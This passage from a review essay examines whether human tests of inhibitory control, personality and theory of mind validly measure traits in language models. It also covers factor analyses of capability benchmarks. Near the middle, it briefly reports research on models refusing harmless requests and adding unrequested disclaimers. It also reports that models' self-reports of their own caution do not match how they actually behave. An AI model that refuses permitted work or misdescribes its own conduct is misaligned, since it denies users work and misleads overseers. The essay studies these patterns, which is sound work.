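The reason is that the test statistic uses one task at a time. For $N$ models whose interference scores have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, it is

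$$t = \frac{m\sqrt{N}}{s}$$

and nothing in it depends on whether the same models struggle on both tasks. Outcome 2 wouldn't establish a restraint factor either, since general capability might explain the whole correlation.

In *Machine Psychophysics*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the largest set of models in these experiments, 108 vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The open models ranged from 1 to 110 billion parameters, and the proprietary ones included GPT-4o. Each model did a Stroop task (84 trials) and two flanker tasks, one with letters and one with numbers (180 trials each). The model chose between two answers on every trial, and half of the trials contained conflict.

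Conflict lowered accuracy on all three tasks, with a t of 8.99 for Stroop, 17.88 for letters and 16.85 for numbers. If the t-tests were paired by model, dividing by $\sqrt{108}$ gives average effects of 0.87, 1.72 and 1.62 standard deviations. So the models differed considerably in how much interference they showed, especially on Stroop, and there was plenty of variation to correlate.

Luo and colleagues describe the correlations between the letter and number flankers as high, without giving a coefficient, and take them as evidence of convergent validity. These are nearly the same test with different characters, so even a very strong correlation would reveal little about inhibitory control in general. A correlation between Stroop and flanker would be more informative, but they do not report one. In a shorter conference version, they nevertheless suggest that models use "a general cognitive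 control mechanism across tasks", a claim the published results do not support.

The models also took harder "squared" versions of the tasks, in which the answer options contain conflict too. In squared Stroop, the model sees a coloured word and picks the option whose meaning matches the colour. For RED in blue ink, the right option is BLUE, even if BLUE appears in red. No model was close to perfect on both the fully matching and the fully conflicting trials. GPT-4o handled the standard conflicts but had trouble with the squared versions.

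In the squared flanker tasks, models did worse when only the answer options clashed than when only the target did. The pattern was reversed in squared Stroop. This is another difference between averages, so it can't show whether the tasks correlate, but it gives some reason to doubt that they make the same demands.

Model size alone could make Stroop and flanker scores correlate across the 108 models. On the standard tasks, most models with roughly 3 to 30 billion parameters were nearly perfect on trials without conflict but below chance on trials with it, which means they tended to choose the distractor rather than guess. The largest models did well on both kinds of trial.

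The 108 rows of scores could partly answer the question. An analyst would correlate Stroop interference with flanker interference, then check how much of the correlation remained after controlling for model size and general accuracy. Luo and colleagues' 238 control trials might serve as the measure of general accuracy. They tested component skills, such as naming the colour of a square or reading a single word, and models averaged 85% on them.

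Noise would make the result somewhat less precise. If a model's true accuracy is 95% without conflict and 70% with it, 42 Stroop trials of each kind would give an interference score with a standard error of about 8 points.

### Comparisons with other abilities

Studies that also test other abilities help separate restraint from general capability. De Langis and colleagues gave six open models a set of working memory tests, a flanker test and the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The models were a smaller and a larger version each of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

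The models did better than people on most of the memory tests. They repeated 50 digits almost without error, whereas people typically manage about seven. In the operation span test, which alternates sums to check with items to remember, the models scored 92 to 99%, compared with about 53% for people.

The models did much worse on the card sorting test, where they have to work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number. The rule changes without warning every 10 to 15 cards. With instructions like those given to people, the models sorted 12 to 32% of cards correctly, while healthy adults get about 77%. De Langis and colleagues conclude that in models, unlike in people, a larger working memory does not go with better performance on the other executive tasks.

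They give no correlation coefficient to show that this link is absent. The models scored above people on one test and below them on another, but this again compares averages and is compatible with any correlation between the two tests across models. The accuracies in their tables give a correlation between repeating 15 digits backwards and card sorting of .32 with the plain instructions, .74 when the prompt also suggests a strategy, and .32 again when the prompt sets out the strategy under headings.

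With six models, even the correlation of .74 has a 95% confidence interval from −.18 to .97, which is consistent with both a strong link and no link. Operation span is even less useful here because the models all scored within seven points of each other.

The models' rankings also depended on the wording of the prompt. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, an earlier version of the study, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) ran every task with 30 variations of the prompt. When one model beat another by at least 10 points, they checked how often the other model won by as much under different wording. For Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of a reversal was .16 across the five tasks. A correlation based on a single prompt is hard to trust if a change of punctuation or phrasing can reverse the order of two models.

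In *Boundaries of executive functions in large language models*, Zhang, Qiu and Zhao tested only GPT-4o, so they could not measure a correlation across models. They told it to respond like a person, ran 120 simulated participants and compared them with 1,970 adults. On Stroop, GPT-4o's interference was 89 milliseconds, compared with 52 in people. On go/no-go, it made no errors on either go or no-go trials, whereas people were less accurate on no-go trials. The researchers infer that the two tasks, which psychologists usually group together, depend on different computations.

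That may be right, but the same scores could arise if go/no-go is too easy for GPT-4o. The 120 simulated participants don't help decide between these explanations, since they are repeated runs of one model at a setting that makes its output nearly deterministic. Differences between the runs are mostly noise, unlike differences between people. If every test-taker scores 100% on a task, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with scores on other tasks.

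Zhang and colleagues found a slight sign of difficulty on the no-go trials, where GPT-4o's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the words it produces, was higher than on go trials. A graded measure like this might show differences between capable models that all score perfectly on a test, though it would have to mean the same thing in each model.

The instruction to act like a person raises another doubt about the Stroop result. GPT-4o's training data probably included many descriptions of the Stroop effect, which it could imitate. But people's go/no-go errors are also well known, and GPT-4o did not reproduce those.

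### Failures of control and other explanations

De Langis and colleagues used a flanker test in which the model sees a row of letters and answers A if the middle letter is X or C and L if it is B or V. They presented 32 rows of 5 to 11 letters, each with all 30 prompts. The six models were almost perfect when the surrounding letters matched the same answer as the middle one. When the letters clashed, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%, compared with 93 to 96% in people. Even when a model answered a clashing row correctly, it gave the right answer a lower probability. De Langis and colleagues interpret this as a weakness in attentional control.

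But a model can get the matching rows right without finding the middle letter, because every letter in the row leads to the same answer. High accuracy on those rows therefore doesn't show that the models could do the task apart from handling the conflict. A model would score about 50% on the clashing rows if it found the middle letter half the time and followed the surrounding letters otherwise, or if it guessed whenever the letters led to different answers.

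De Langis and colleagues acknowledged in the earlier version that models might have trouble with the idea of a centre. In the later paper, one reasoning model considered whether "the middle letter" might mean the third in the sequence, which offers some support for this. (Models can also misunderstand the n-back memory test.) Asking for the middle letter in rows of unrelated letters would help to distinguish trouble identifying the middle position from trouble with inhibition.

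Tokenisation could also make the task harder for reasons unrelated to control. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, which often contain several characters, so a token could merge the middle letter with its neighbour. De Langis and colleagues checked that no token in their rows combined two letters. This rules out merging as an explanation, but the model still has to work out which of up to 11 tokens is in the middle.

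The card sorting results are weak evidence about inhibition. In people, the error that suggests poor inhibition is continuing to use the old rule after it has changed. In the 2026 paper, these errors made up at most 10% of the models' responses and 12% of healthy adults' responses. Other errors made up 39 to 81% of the models' responses, but only 9% of the adults'. The models mostly failed to learn any rule, so they had no habit to suppress. But the earlier version of the study, which used the same six models and the same number of cards, put errors from the old rule at 31 to 50% of responses. Changes in the prompts or the scoring may explain the difference, but either way it would be unwise to use this error count as a measure of inhibition.

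The strongest claim of a deficit comes from *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (Patel, Wang and Fan, 2025), a preprint whose final version was published in PNAS Nexus in 2026. The main experiments used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model received an image containing a list of up to 40 words and had to either read the words or name their colours. The lists contained colour names that matched the colours they were shown in, colour names that clashed with them, a mixture of both, neutral office words, or strings of the letter X.

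Both models did much worse as the clashing lists grew. According to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly on lists of five words, 57% on lists of ten, 22% on lists of 20 and 15% on lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named 76% correctly at 20 words but only 24% at 40. People stay at around 95% even in tests lasting up to an hour. Mixed lists were even harder, and Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw* reports accuracy near 0% on their clashing items.

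The models failed only when long lists were combined with competing words, and when they failed, they read the words instead of naming the colours. The control conditions suggest that list length alone does not explain this. The models read the words almost perfectly, so they could make out 40 small words and keep their place. *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they also named the colours of strings of X almost perfectly, so they could see the colours.

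This looks like a failure to keep following the instruction. Miyake and Friedman attribute the common executive factor in people to the ability to keep a goal active, so the result fits their account at least as well as it fits a specific failure of inhibition. Such a failure to follow the instruction might also explain why mixed lists are harder. A model that reads a matching item gives the right answer without following the instruction, which may make it more likely to read the other items too.

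*AI fails classic attention test*, in PNAS Nexus, describes an exchange in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet made errors on a Stroop test despite understanding it. Given a ten-word list without instructions, the model recognised the test and began matching words to colours, but got only seven of the ten right. The example comes from a single conversation, and the model usually did fairly well on that list.

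Image reading is harder to rule out as a cause of errors, because a model may perceive colours well when there is no word to read but fail to perceive them when there is one. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested CLIP, an older model that matches images to captions, on 23,338 Stroop images. In nearly all of them, the word conflicted with the ink colour. CLIP identified the word 99.5% of the time and the ink colour 15.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten colours.

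Many vision-language models use CLIP or a similar encoder to convert images into input for the language model. If this step loses the colour information because of the word, the language model can't correct the error through inhibition, and the error isn't due to a lack of executive control. This may be what happens in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published how these models process images.

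It can't account for every failure, because Hou and colleagues also found strong Stroop interference in text-only tests. In those tests, they found less consistent flanker interference and no reliable excess of go/no-go errors.

There is also some evidence that models do have the response to conflict that Patel and his colleagues say they lack. People usually handle a clashing item better if the previous item also clashed, which psychologists attribute to increased control. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025) reports the same pattern in 12 of 13 models, and the exception probably did too well for an improvement to show. A simpler explanation than increased control is that a clashing item makes the task clearer, since on a matching item the word and the colour give the same answer.

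In one of the models, InternVL 3.5 4B, Hu located a group of internal features that responded to conflict. Removing them increased errors on clashing items and barely affected matching ones, so these features specifically help with Stroop conflict. Removing the same features during a flanker test would show whether they also help with other kinds of conflict, which would test for a shared mechanism more directly than a correlation between scores.

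### Step-by-step reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. De Langis and colleagues compared two models with and without this on the flanker test:

| Model | Matching rows | Clashing rows | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.4% | 47.1% | 47.3 points |
| with reasoning | 97.7% | 91.0% | 6.7 points |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 91.7% | 63.8% | 27.9 points |
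| with reasoning | 99.4% | 98.5% | 0.9 points |

With reasoning, the Qwen model did better on clashing rows than people typically do, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed inability to ignore distractors. However, the models needed several hundred tokens or more for a decision that people make in less than half a second, and they wrote as much for matching rows as for clashing ones.

Patel had a similar problem with GPT-5, which sometimes wrote and ran a program that solved the Stroop task perfectly. He told Dolan that both code and written reasoning avoid the test, much as a person could by blurring their vision until the words were unreadable. De Langis and colleagues originally left out reasoning models because, they argued, the human tests measure quick responses made without deliberation.

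The objection is fair if the aim is to find out whether a model has a mechanism like human inhibition. Reasoning may break one difficult choice into easy steps, such as listing the letters, finding the middle one and looking up its answer, which leave no tempting response to suppress. The objection matters less for predicting what a model will do. A user who wants a model to ignore a distraction benefits from the right answer however the model reaches it, and the definition of inhibitory control does not exclude deliberate methods.

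A factor analysis should treat all models alike. If a study mixes models that reason with models that don't, scores on every test that reasoning improves will tend to correlate, and the analyst could mistake the effect of reasoning for inhibitory control. The effect also varies across tests. On card sorting, a reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B scored between 14 and 30%, depending on the prompt, and the ordinary version scored between 28 and 33%. The reasoning version often failed to finish within a 30,000-token limit.

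It is unclear how far the published failures apply to current models. None of the four main studies tested a model released in 2026. Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. In September 2025, Patel and his colleagues repeated their test with a smaller sample on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have also been replaced. TechRadar reports that the researchers found only "slight" improvements.

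The abstract of the PNAS Nexus paper describes the attention mechanism of these models as "fundamentally limited" in resolving conflict over long contexts. In his interview with Dolan, Patel was more cautious and said that models could probably handle longer lists reliably with more training data. He would regard that as a skill learned for one task, whereas people have general control that needs little practice. Researchers could test this by training models on long Stroop lists and checking whether they also improve on flanker tasks.

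## Whether human tests measure the same thing in models

A flanker test might rank people by how well they ignore distractors but rank language models by how well they find the middle of a row. Accuracy scores alone would not show the difference. Psychologists have the same worry whenever they translate a test or give it to a new age group, so they check for measurement invariance, which means that the test relates to the underlying trait in the same way in both populations.

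### What has to match

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on giving human tests to AI, write the relation between score and trait as

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $X_i$ is the score on test $i$, and $\xi$ is the test-taker's standing on the trait, with 0 as the human average. The loading $\lambda_i$ is the number of points that one unit of the trait adds. The intercept $\alpha_i$ is the typical score at $\xi = 0$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else that affects the score. A test is fully invariant if test-takers with the same $\xi$ have the same distribution of scores whatever group $g$ they belong to:

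$$F(X \mid \xi, g) = F(X \mid \xi)$$

To check whether a test measures the same thing in two groups, researchers usually fit one factor model to both at once. They then force more and more of its parameters to be equal across the groups and see whether the fit gets much worse.

Configural invariance requires only that the same tests load on the same factors. A researcher who finds it can say that the tests group together in the same way in people and models, but cannot compare any quantities between the two.

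Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, meaning that a one-unit difference in the trait corresponds to the same difference in test score for models and people. Researchers can then compare relationships between traits, such as whether inhibition is as strongly related to working memory in models as in people.

Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts and allows comparisons of averages. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, treats it as the minimum for comparing the scores of people and models directly. (For ratings on a scale, the equivalent is equal thresholds between neighbouring answers.)

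Suppose that no-go accuracy is $80 + 6\xi$ percent in people and $88 + 6\xi$ percent in models, where $\xi$ is inhibition and its average is 0. The loadings are equal, but the models' intercept is 8 points higher because untimed text makes the task easier at every level of inhibition. A person with average inhibition would score 80% and a model 88%, and a researcher who compared the average scores would mistake the effect of the format for better inhibition. If the models' loading were 2 instead of 6, a 6-point gap between two models would represent three units of the trait, compared with one unit between two people.

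A claim that models have weaker inhibitory control than people therefore requires scalar invariance between the two groups. Researchers can look for an inhibitory control factor among models without human data, but the tests must work the same way across those models. If a test measures comprehension in small models and resistance to conflict in large ones, a single set of loadings describes neither group.

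### The same score by two routes

In a hypothetical go/no-go test with 75 go trials and 25 no-go trials, the rule is to press for any shade of blue. A person working quickly gets used to pressing and presses on 5 no-go trials despite seeing the colour correctly. They also miss 3 go trials through inattention.

A model takes the same test in text, with no time limit and no tendency to press. It gets 5 no-go trials wrong because it classifies "teal" and "jade" as blue, and 3 go trials wrong because it doesn't classify "cobalt" as blue.

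The person and the model both have a hit rate of 96% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Signal detection theory can't distinguish them, since $d'$ is 2.59 and $c$ is −0.45 for both. But the person's false alarms come from failed inhibition, while the model's come from vocabulary. Across models of this kind, the no-go score would not load on inhibition at all.

Changing the test would show the difference. If go trials were rare, the person would have less of a habit to resist and would make fewer false alarms, while the model would do no better. If the test used plain colour names, the model's errors would disappear and the person's would remain.

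In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) report a similar result for a test of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe. They examined the internals of Qwen2.5-14B and, for some analyses, Gemma 2 27B, and found components that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. These components respond to a character's false belief, but also to an outdated photograph, which involves no mind. The models may also have components specific to beliefs, but a correct answer doesn't show that they used them.

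### Evidence from questionnaires

Most direct tests of whether human factors carry over to models use personality questionnaires. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave a 60-item Big Five test to Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model answered as 100 different personas, such as a vegan who does yoga and works in marketing. The table shows the CFI for three versions of the human factor model when earlier questions and answers stayed in the prompt.

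| | One factor per trait | Three sub-factors per trait | All five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | .49 | .61 | .32 |
| GPT-3.5 | .74 | .39 | .36 |
| GPT-4 | .78 | .55 | .58 |
| People | .79 | .90 | .71 |

The human figures come from other samples, and the last one comes from a different Big Five questionnaire. None of the values reaches the usual standard of .95, even for people. With one factor per trait, GPT-4's answers fit about as well as people's, but with three sub-factors, people's answers fit fairly well and GPT-4's fit badly. A principal component analysis also sorted the items into five clean groups for people, but not for any of the models. Since the human factor model didn't fit any language model acceptably, Sühr and colleagues could not compare loadings or intercepts.

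One reason for the misfit is that the models tended to agree with opposite statements, such as that they are introverted and that they are extraverted. On a 5-point scale, a respondent who strongly agrees with everything has an agreement bias of 4 points, and one who answers consistently has a bias of 0. People averaged close to 0 on a similar questionnaire, compared with 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models. Even so, GPT-4's answers on the 60-item test had a Cronbach's alpha, a common index of reliability, of .92, compared with .87 for people's answers.

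*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared answers from 365 people with about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models, which were not given personas. On a questionnaire measuring six traits, the expected factor model had a CFI of .75 in people. The analysis produced impossible correlations above 1 between factors for GPT-3.5 and never reached a solution for GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which ruled out factor analysis. In an exploratory analysis of the other two models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-worded items, so it reflected wording more than personality.

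A researcher who looked only at GPT-4's total scores could have missed the problem and seen evidence of convergent validity. People who score high on honesty and humility should score low on traits such as grandiosity and cruelty, and in the human sample these correlations ranged from −.33 to −.57. In GPT-4 they were weaker, between −.22 and −.24, but still negative.

These two studies each treat one model as a population, so their factors describe how that model's answers vary between runs or personas. A restraint factor describes differences between models, which could have a very different structure. The same limitation applies to an example in the position paper by Sühr and colleagues, where an item about being inventive loads on open-mindedness at .60 in people but at .25 across 100 runs of GPT-4.

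Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, treated each of 17 models as one respondent. They decided against factor analysis because nobody knows what a proper sample of models would be, and relied on correlations instead. Scores on tests of sexism and racism correlated at .47, and two other pairs of scales at .43 and −.37, all in the direction theory predicts. They count this as convergent validity, but with 17 models the 95% confidence intervals for all three correlations include zero.

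The questionnaires were worse at predicting behaviour. The researchers had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advise on moral dilemmas. Models that scored low for sexism or racism tended to show more of that bias in the letters and recommendations. The questionnaire answers also depended on the order of the options. When the researchers reversed it, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test.

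Perhaps these tests fail because their items describe human traits. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 new items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. He found five factors in the answers of 25 models from 17 developers. With one weak exception, the factors reappeared when he split the data or dropped a developer. One of the five, guardedness, covers caution and refusing ambiguous requests.

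But models that described themselves as more guarded did not tend to behave that way. Self-reported guardedness correlated at −.14 with human ratings of the models' responses to ordinary prompts. The human ratings correlated at .63 with those of a panel of AI judges, so the raters were not just guessing. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. So a factor can be stable across models and come from items written for models, yet predict little about how they behave.

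### From self-report to performance

None of these studies used a Stroop, flanker or go/no-go test, and their results apply only partly to such tests. On a questionnaire a model describes itself, whereas a flanker item has a right answer, so a model can't score well by presenting itself favourably. If it answers YES to every item on a balanced test, it scores 50%. A flanker score is already a sample of behaviour, though a narrow one, so the gap between self-description and behaviour is no reason to distrust it.

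Agreement bias helped shape the factors in the questionnaires, and a preference for one answer word or position could also shape the factors in a battery of restraint tests that share an answer format. Performance tests could also lose the factor structure they show in humans when they are given to models, but we can't tell from the questionnaire studies whether they do.

Theory-of-mind tests are a closer parallel because they have right answers. In the false-belief task, one character puts an object in a box, another moves it to a basket, and the test-taker must predict where the first character will look. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 192 such passages to 41 open models. Only 14 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The best model scored 74.5% and people scored 82.7%. Accuracy rose by about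 8 points with each tenfold increase in parameters.

On the same passages, how closely models resembled people depended on which effect was measured. Whether the character saw the move affected people more than it affected any model. But both people and models attributed false beliefs more often after "John thinks" than after "John looks", and the size of this effect in people was well within the range of the models' effects.

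A single task can't show whether theory-of-mind tests agree with each other. Researchers are still studying this, and a talk notice from Rutgers (2026) lists convergent-validity analyses among the approaches Trott is exploring. Even close variants of a test can apparently give different results. Lin's workflow paper cites a case in which GPT-4's accuracy on a false-belief item fell from 97.5% to 0% when the object was *on* a box instead of *in* it.

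### Moving inhibition tasks into text

A model may score low on an inhibition task because it is doing a different task. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) studied this possibility with the n-back test, where the test-taker sees a series of letters and compares each one with the letter $n$ steps earlier. They had each model name the earlier letter to show which comparison it was making.

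All eight models were perfect on 1-back. On 2-back, four of them named the right letter at most 15% of the time. The weakest, Qwen 1.5 14B, nearly always named the letter one step back, which is the correct answer for 1-back. Even after ten short practice rounds with feedback, it failed to give two correct answers in a row. Llama 3.1 70B scored 99% on 2-back and did fairly well even on 10-back. The 2-back scores alone would suggest an enormous difference in working memory between these two models, but Qwen had never understood the instructions.

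Conflict tasks tend to have odd instructions, while tests of arithmetic or vocabulary have familiar ones. If models differ in how well they follow odd instructions, their scores on the conflict tasks will correlate. Controlling for arithmetic and vocabulary may not remove this correlation, which could then be mistaken for an inhibitory control factor.

Gemma 2 27B, by contrast, began the 2-back test correctly but drifted into 1-back about halfway through. To find out why, Hu and Lewis replaced its earlier answers with 1-back answers. The more of these it had in its context, the more it went on giving them, while a history of correct answers had a weaker effect. A model can reread its old answers, so one early mistake can lead to errors on many later trials, even though the drift looks like a person losing track of the goal. The trials are then not independent, so a score from 100 of them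 is less precise than it appears.

Researchers can keep early errors from spreading to later trials by starting a new conversation for each item, but in go/no-go tests that may remove the habit the test depends on. The model has not answered PRESS before, so it only has to match the label WITHHOLD to a colour. Leaving earlier trials visible might create a habit of answering PRESS, but it would also let early errors spread.

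The text version of the Stroop test has a similar difficulty because it gives the colour as a written label. The word and the label are both text, so a model has no obvious reason to favour one over the other. Researchers can check for this by also asking for the word and seeing whether the label interferes with that answer less than the word interferes with naming the colour. The image version passes this check, since Patel and colleagues' models were far better at reading long lists of words than at naming the colours of the words.

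Most tasks also lose their time pressure. Without response times, a model's accuracy has to carry the whole effect, and a capable model may score 100% with or without conflict. One substitute is the log odds, which Trott and colleagues used for the false-belief task. On a flanker item where the right answer is NO, it would be

$$\log p(\text{NO}) - \log p(\text{YES})$$

If a model gives the correct answer, NO, a probability of .95 without conflict and .70 with it, and gives YES the rest, the log odds of NO fall from 2.94 to 0.85. This drop shows the effect of the conflict even though the model answers correctly both times. But many developers don't provide these probabilities, and Contreras could get them for only 7 of his 25 models. No established method converts a drop in log odds into milliseconds, either.

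Finally, the training data of language models probably includes descriptions of the tests. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, warns that a model may recognise an item and give a memorised answer. Researchers can write new items or choose material that is newer than the model, as Peereboom and colleagues did with one of their questionnaires. New Stroop items are easy to generate, but the test is so well known that a model may still recognise it and have learned that the word is meant to mislead.

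### Preschoolers and chimpanzees

Psychologists have tried to adapt these tests for another species. In *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees*, Völter, Reindl and colleagues (2022) built nine tasks that need no language, three each for inhibition, working memory and shifting attention, and gave them to 185 children aged 3 to 5 and 55 chimpanzees. In the inhibition tasks, the test-taker had to choose an opaque container with a hidden reward over a transparent one whose reward was visible but out of reach.

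The researchers first checked that the three inhibition tasks produced an impulse to inhibit. In these tasks, 82 to 94% of the children's initial choices and 65 to 85% of the chimpanzees' went to the visible reward. The researchers also checked whether a distracting second task made the memory tasks harder. It made all three harder for the children, but in one of them the chimpanzees scored 65% with the distraction and 63% without it. The researchers could therefore see, without any factor analysis, that this task did not make the same demand on both species.

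Even with this preparation, the factor structure remained unclear. The three inhibition tasks did not form a factor in either species, and neither did the other two sets of tasks. When the researchers analysed all nine tasks together, they found some shared variance but could not tell whether one, two or three factors explained it best. The chimpanzee sample was small, with a standard error of about .14 for each correlation, but the structure was also unclear in the sample of 185 children. The study did not directly compare the two species' abilities, which would have been risky because in one inhibition task the chimpanzees chose correctly only 16% of the time and the children 74%.

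A researcher could easily check whether a model has a habit of giving the tempting response by showing it the items without the instruction to hold back and recording how often it gives that response. If it rarely does, a good score on the real test is not evidence of restraint.

### New tests or adapted ones

In their position paper, Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI and build new ones instead. They compare the practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, which has no pulse even if the device shows a number. Psychologists choose and calibrate the items of a human test for a particular population, and models don't belong to it. The trait may not exist in models, or may take a form that no human test would detect. Correlations with other tests aren't enough to show that a test measures the trait in models, because model size and the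 amount of training data could explain them.

Lin shares much of this criticism but would keep some psychological concepts. His review proposes "computational analogs", which preserve a concept's role in a theory while allowing for differences between biological and computational systems. His workflow paper describes how to build a test for such an analog. Researchers remove wording that only makes sense for people, tie the items to observable output, and give the concept a cautious name. They then check reliability, factor structure, and correlations with other measures from scratch. Studies that make stronger claims need more of this evidence.

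Both positions require new validation, but they differ on where the concept should come from. Sühr and colleagues have a strong case on personality, because traits such as anxiety presuppose feelings that nobody has shown models to have. Inhibitory control is easier to apply to models, because it requires only a response that the test-taker tends to give and a task that calls for withholding it, and a model can meet both conditions. The adaptation strategy is weaker in that researchers still dispute whether inhibitory control is a separate factor in humans, so there is little established structure to borrow.

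Designing a new test for models doesn't guarantee that it will be valid either, as Contreras's questionnaire shows. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled whether to treat a model as an individual or a population, or what a representative sample of models would be. Tests adapted from human ones have the same problems.

The position paper points out that researchers can intervene on a model in ways they can't on a person, and both camps could use this advantage. Researchers could train copies of one model to give a fixed answer to a certain prompt, varying the number of repetitions across copies, and then tell all the copies to withhold that answer. If the test depends on overcoming a habit, errors should rise with the amount of training, while questions about the instruction itself should stay easy. If errors don't rise, the test probably measures something else.

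## Factor analyses of capability benchmarks

Few experiments with human conflict tasks include both many models and enough other tests to estimate general capability. Capability benchmarks, the exams that developers use to compare models, come closer to providing both. Public leaderboards list the scores of hundreds of models on tests of mathematics, coding, science and reading. Factor analyses of these scores consistently find that one general factor explains much of the variation between models, but they differ in how many other factors they find. Very few of the tests require a model to suppress a response.

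### Studies from 2023 and 2024

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the results of 29 models (GPT-3 and its contemporaries) on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmark results. The tasks correlated at .56 on average. An exploratory factor analysis with oblimin rotation gave three factors, which together explained 82% of the variance. The researchers named them comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Correlations between the factors ranged from .22 to .51.

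The three-factor model fit badly, with a CFI of .70 and an RMSEA of .26, which is unsurprising when there are barely more models than tasks. A Bayesian version of the analysis, which is better suited to small samples, produced nearly the same three groups. But both analyses used the same 29 models, and the reasoning factor depends heavily on two of them. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, the next highest score was 1.04, and 23 of the other 26 models scored below zero. The two InstructGPT models account for 78% of the variation in these scores, so any task on which they did unusually well would tend to load on the reasoning factor, even if the task didn't measure reasoning.

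*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used a much larger sample. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 open models from Hugging Face and had 591 left after removing near-copies and withdrawn models. They chose 12 tests to measure four abilities beneath a general factor: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and specialised knowledge. This four-ability factor model produced negative variance estimates, which are impossible values for a variance. Parallel analysis then suggested a single factor, but a one-factor model also fit poorly.

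They settled on a bifactor model, with a general factor for all 12 tests and a smaller factor for the reading and knowledge tests. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, with an average loading of .81, while loadings on the smaller factor averaged .50. The fit was mostly good (CFI = .984, RMSEA = .089), but only after they had adjusted the model to the data by allowing the residuals of three pairs of similar tests to correlate.

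On the clustered matrix, too, parallel analysis kept the general factor and missed the smaller one. The choice of tests may also have strengthened the general factor, since nine of the 12 consist of questions from one multiple-choice exam, MMLU.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, ran a principal component analysis on the scores of 77 base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%. They describe the three as general capability, reasoning and programming. But they wanted to predict performance on harder tasks from a few numbers, and components can do that well without corresponding to separate abilities.

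### More recent studies

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyses 156 models on ten benchmarks, using scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Benchmark loadings on this factor ranged from .77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to .94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

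The research group Epoch AI found a hint of a second factor in the data behind its capability index, which combines 39 benchmarks into a single score. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a principal component analysis of these data gave a first component that explained about half of the variance and had positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second component was borderline, because it was only about as large as parallel analysis gives for random data. It had positive weights on agent tasks, such as simulated office work and operating a computer, and negative weights on video questions, visual physics puzzles and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, which explains the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

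A negative weight here means that Claude models did worse at mathematics than their general score would predict, not that they were bad at it. Epoch AI's method for handling missing scores may have strengthened the pattern. Each gap was filled with a weighted average from the five most similar models, and the models most similar to a Claude model are probably often other Claude models.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. A single ability may underlie performance on very different tasks, or the abilities may be separate and developers may improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Claudiness is slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and the Claude models of the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

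If developers train each new model both to follow instructions more strictly and to do harder mathematics, restraint will rise with the general factor even if the two are otherwise unrelated. The correlation would not hold for a developer who neglected one of these kinds of training.

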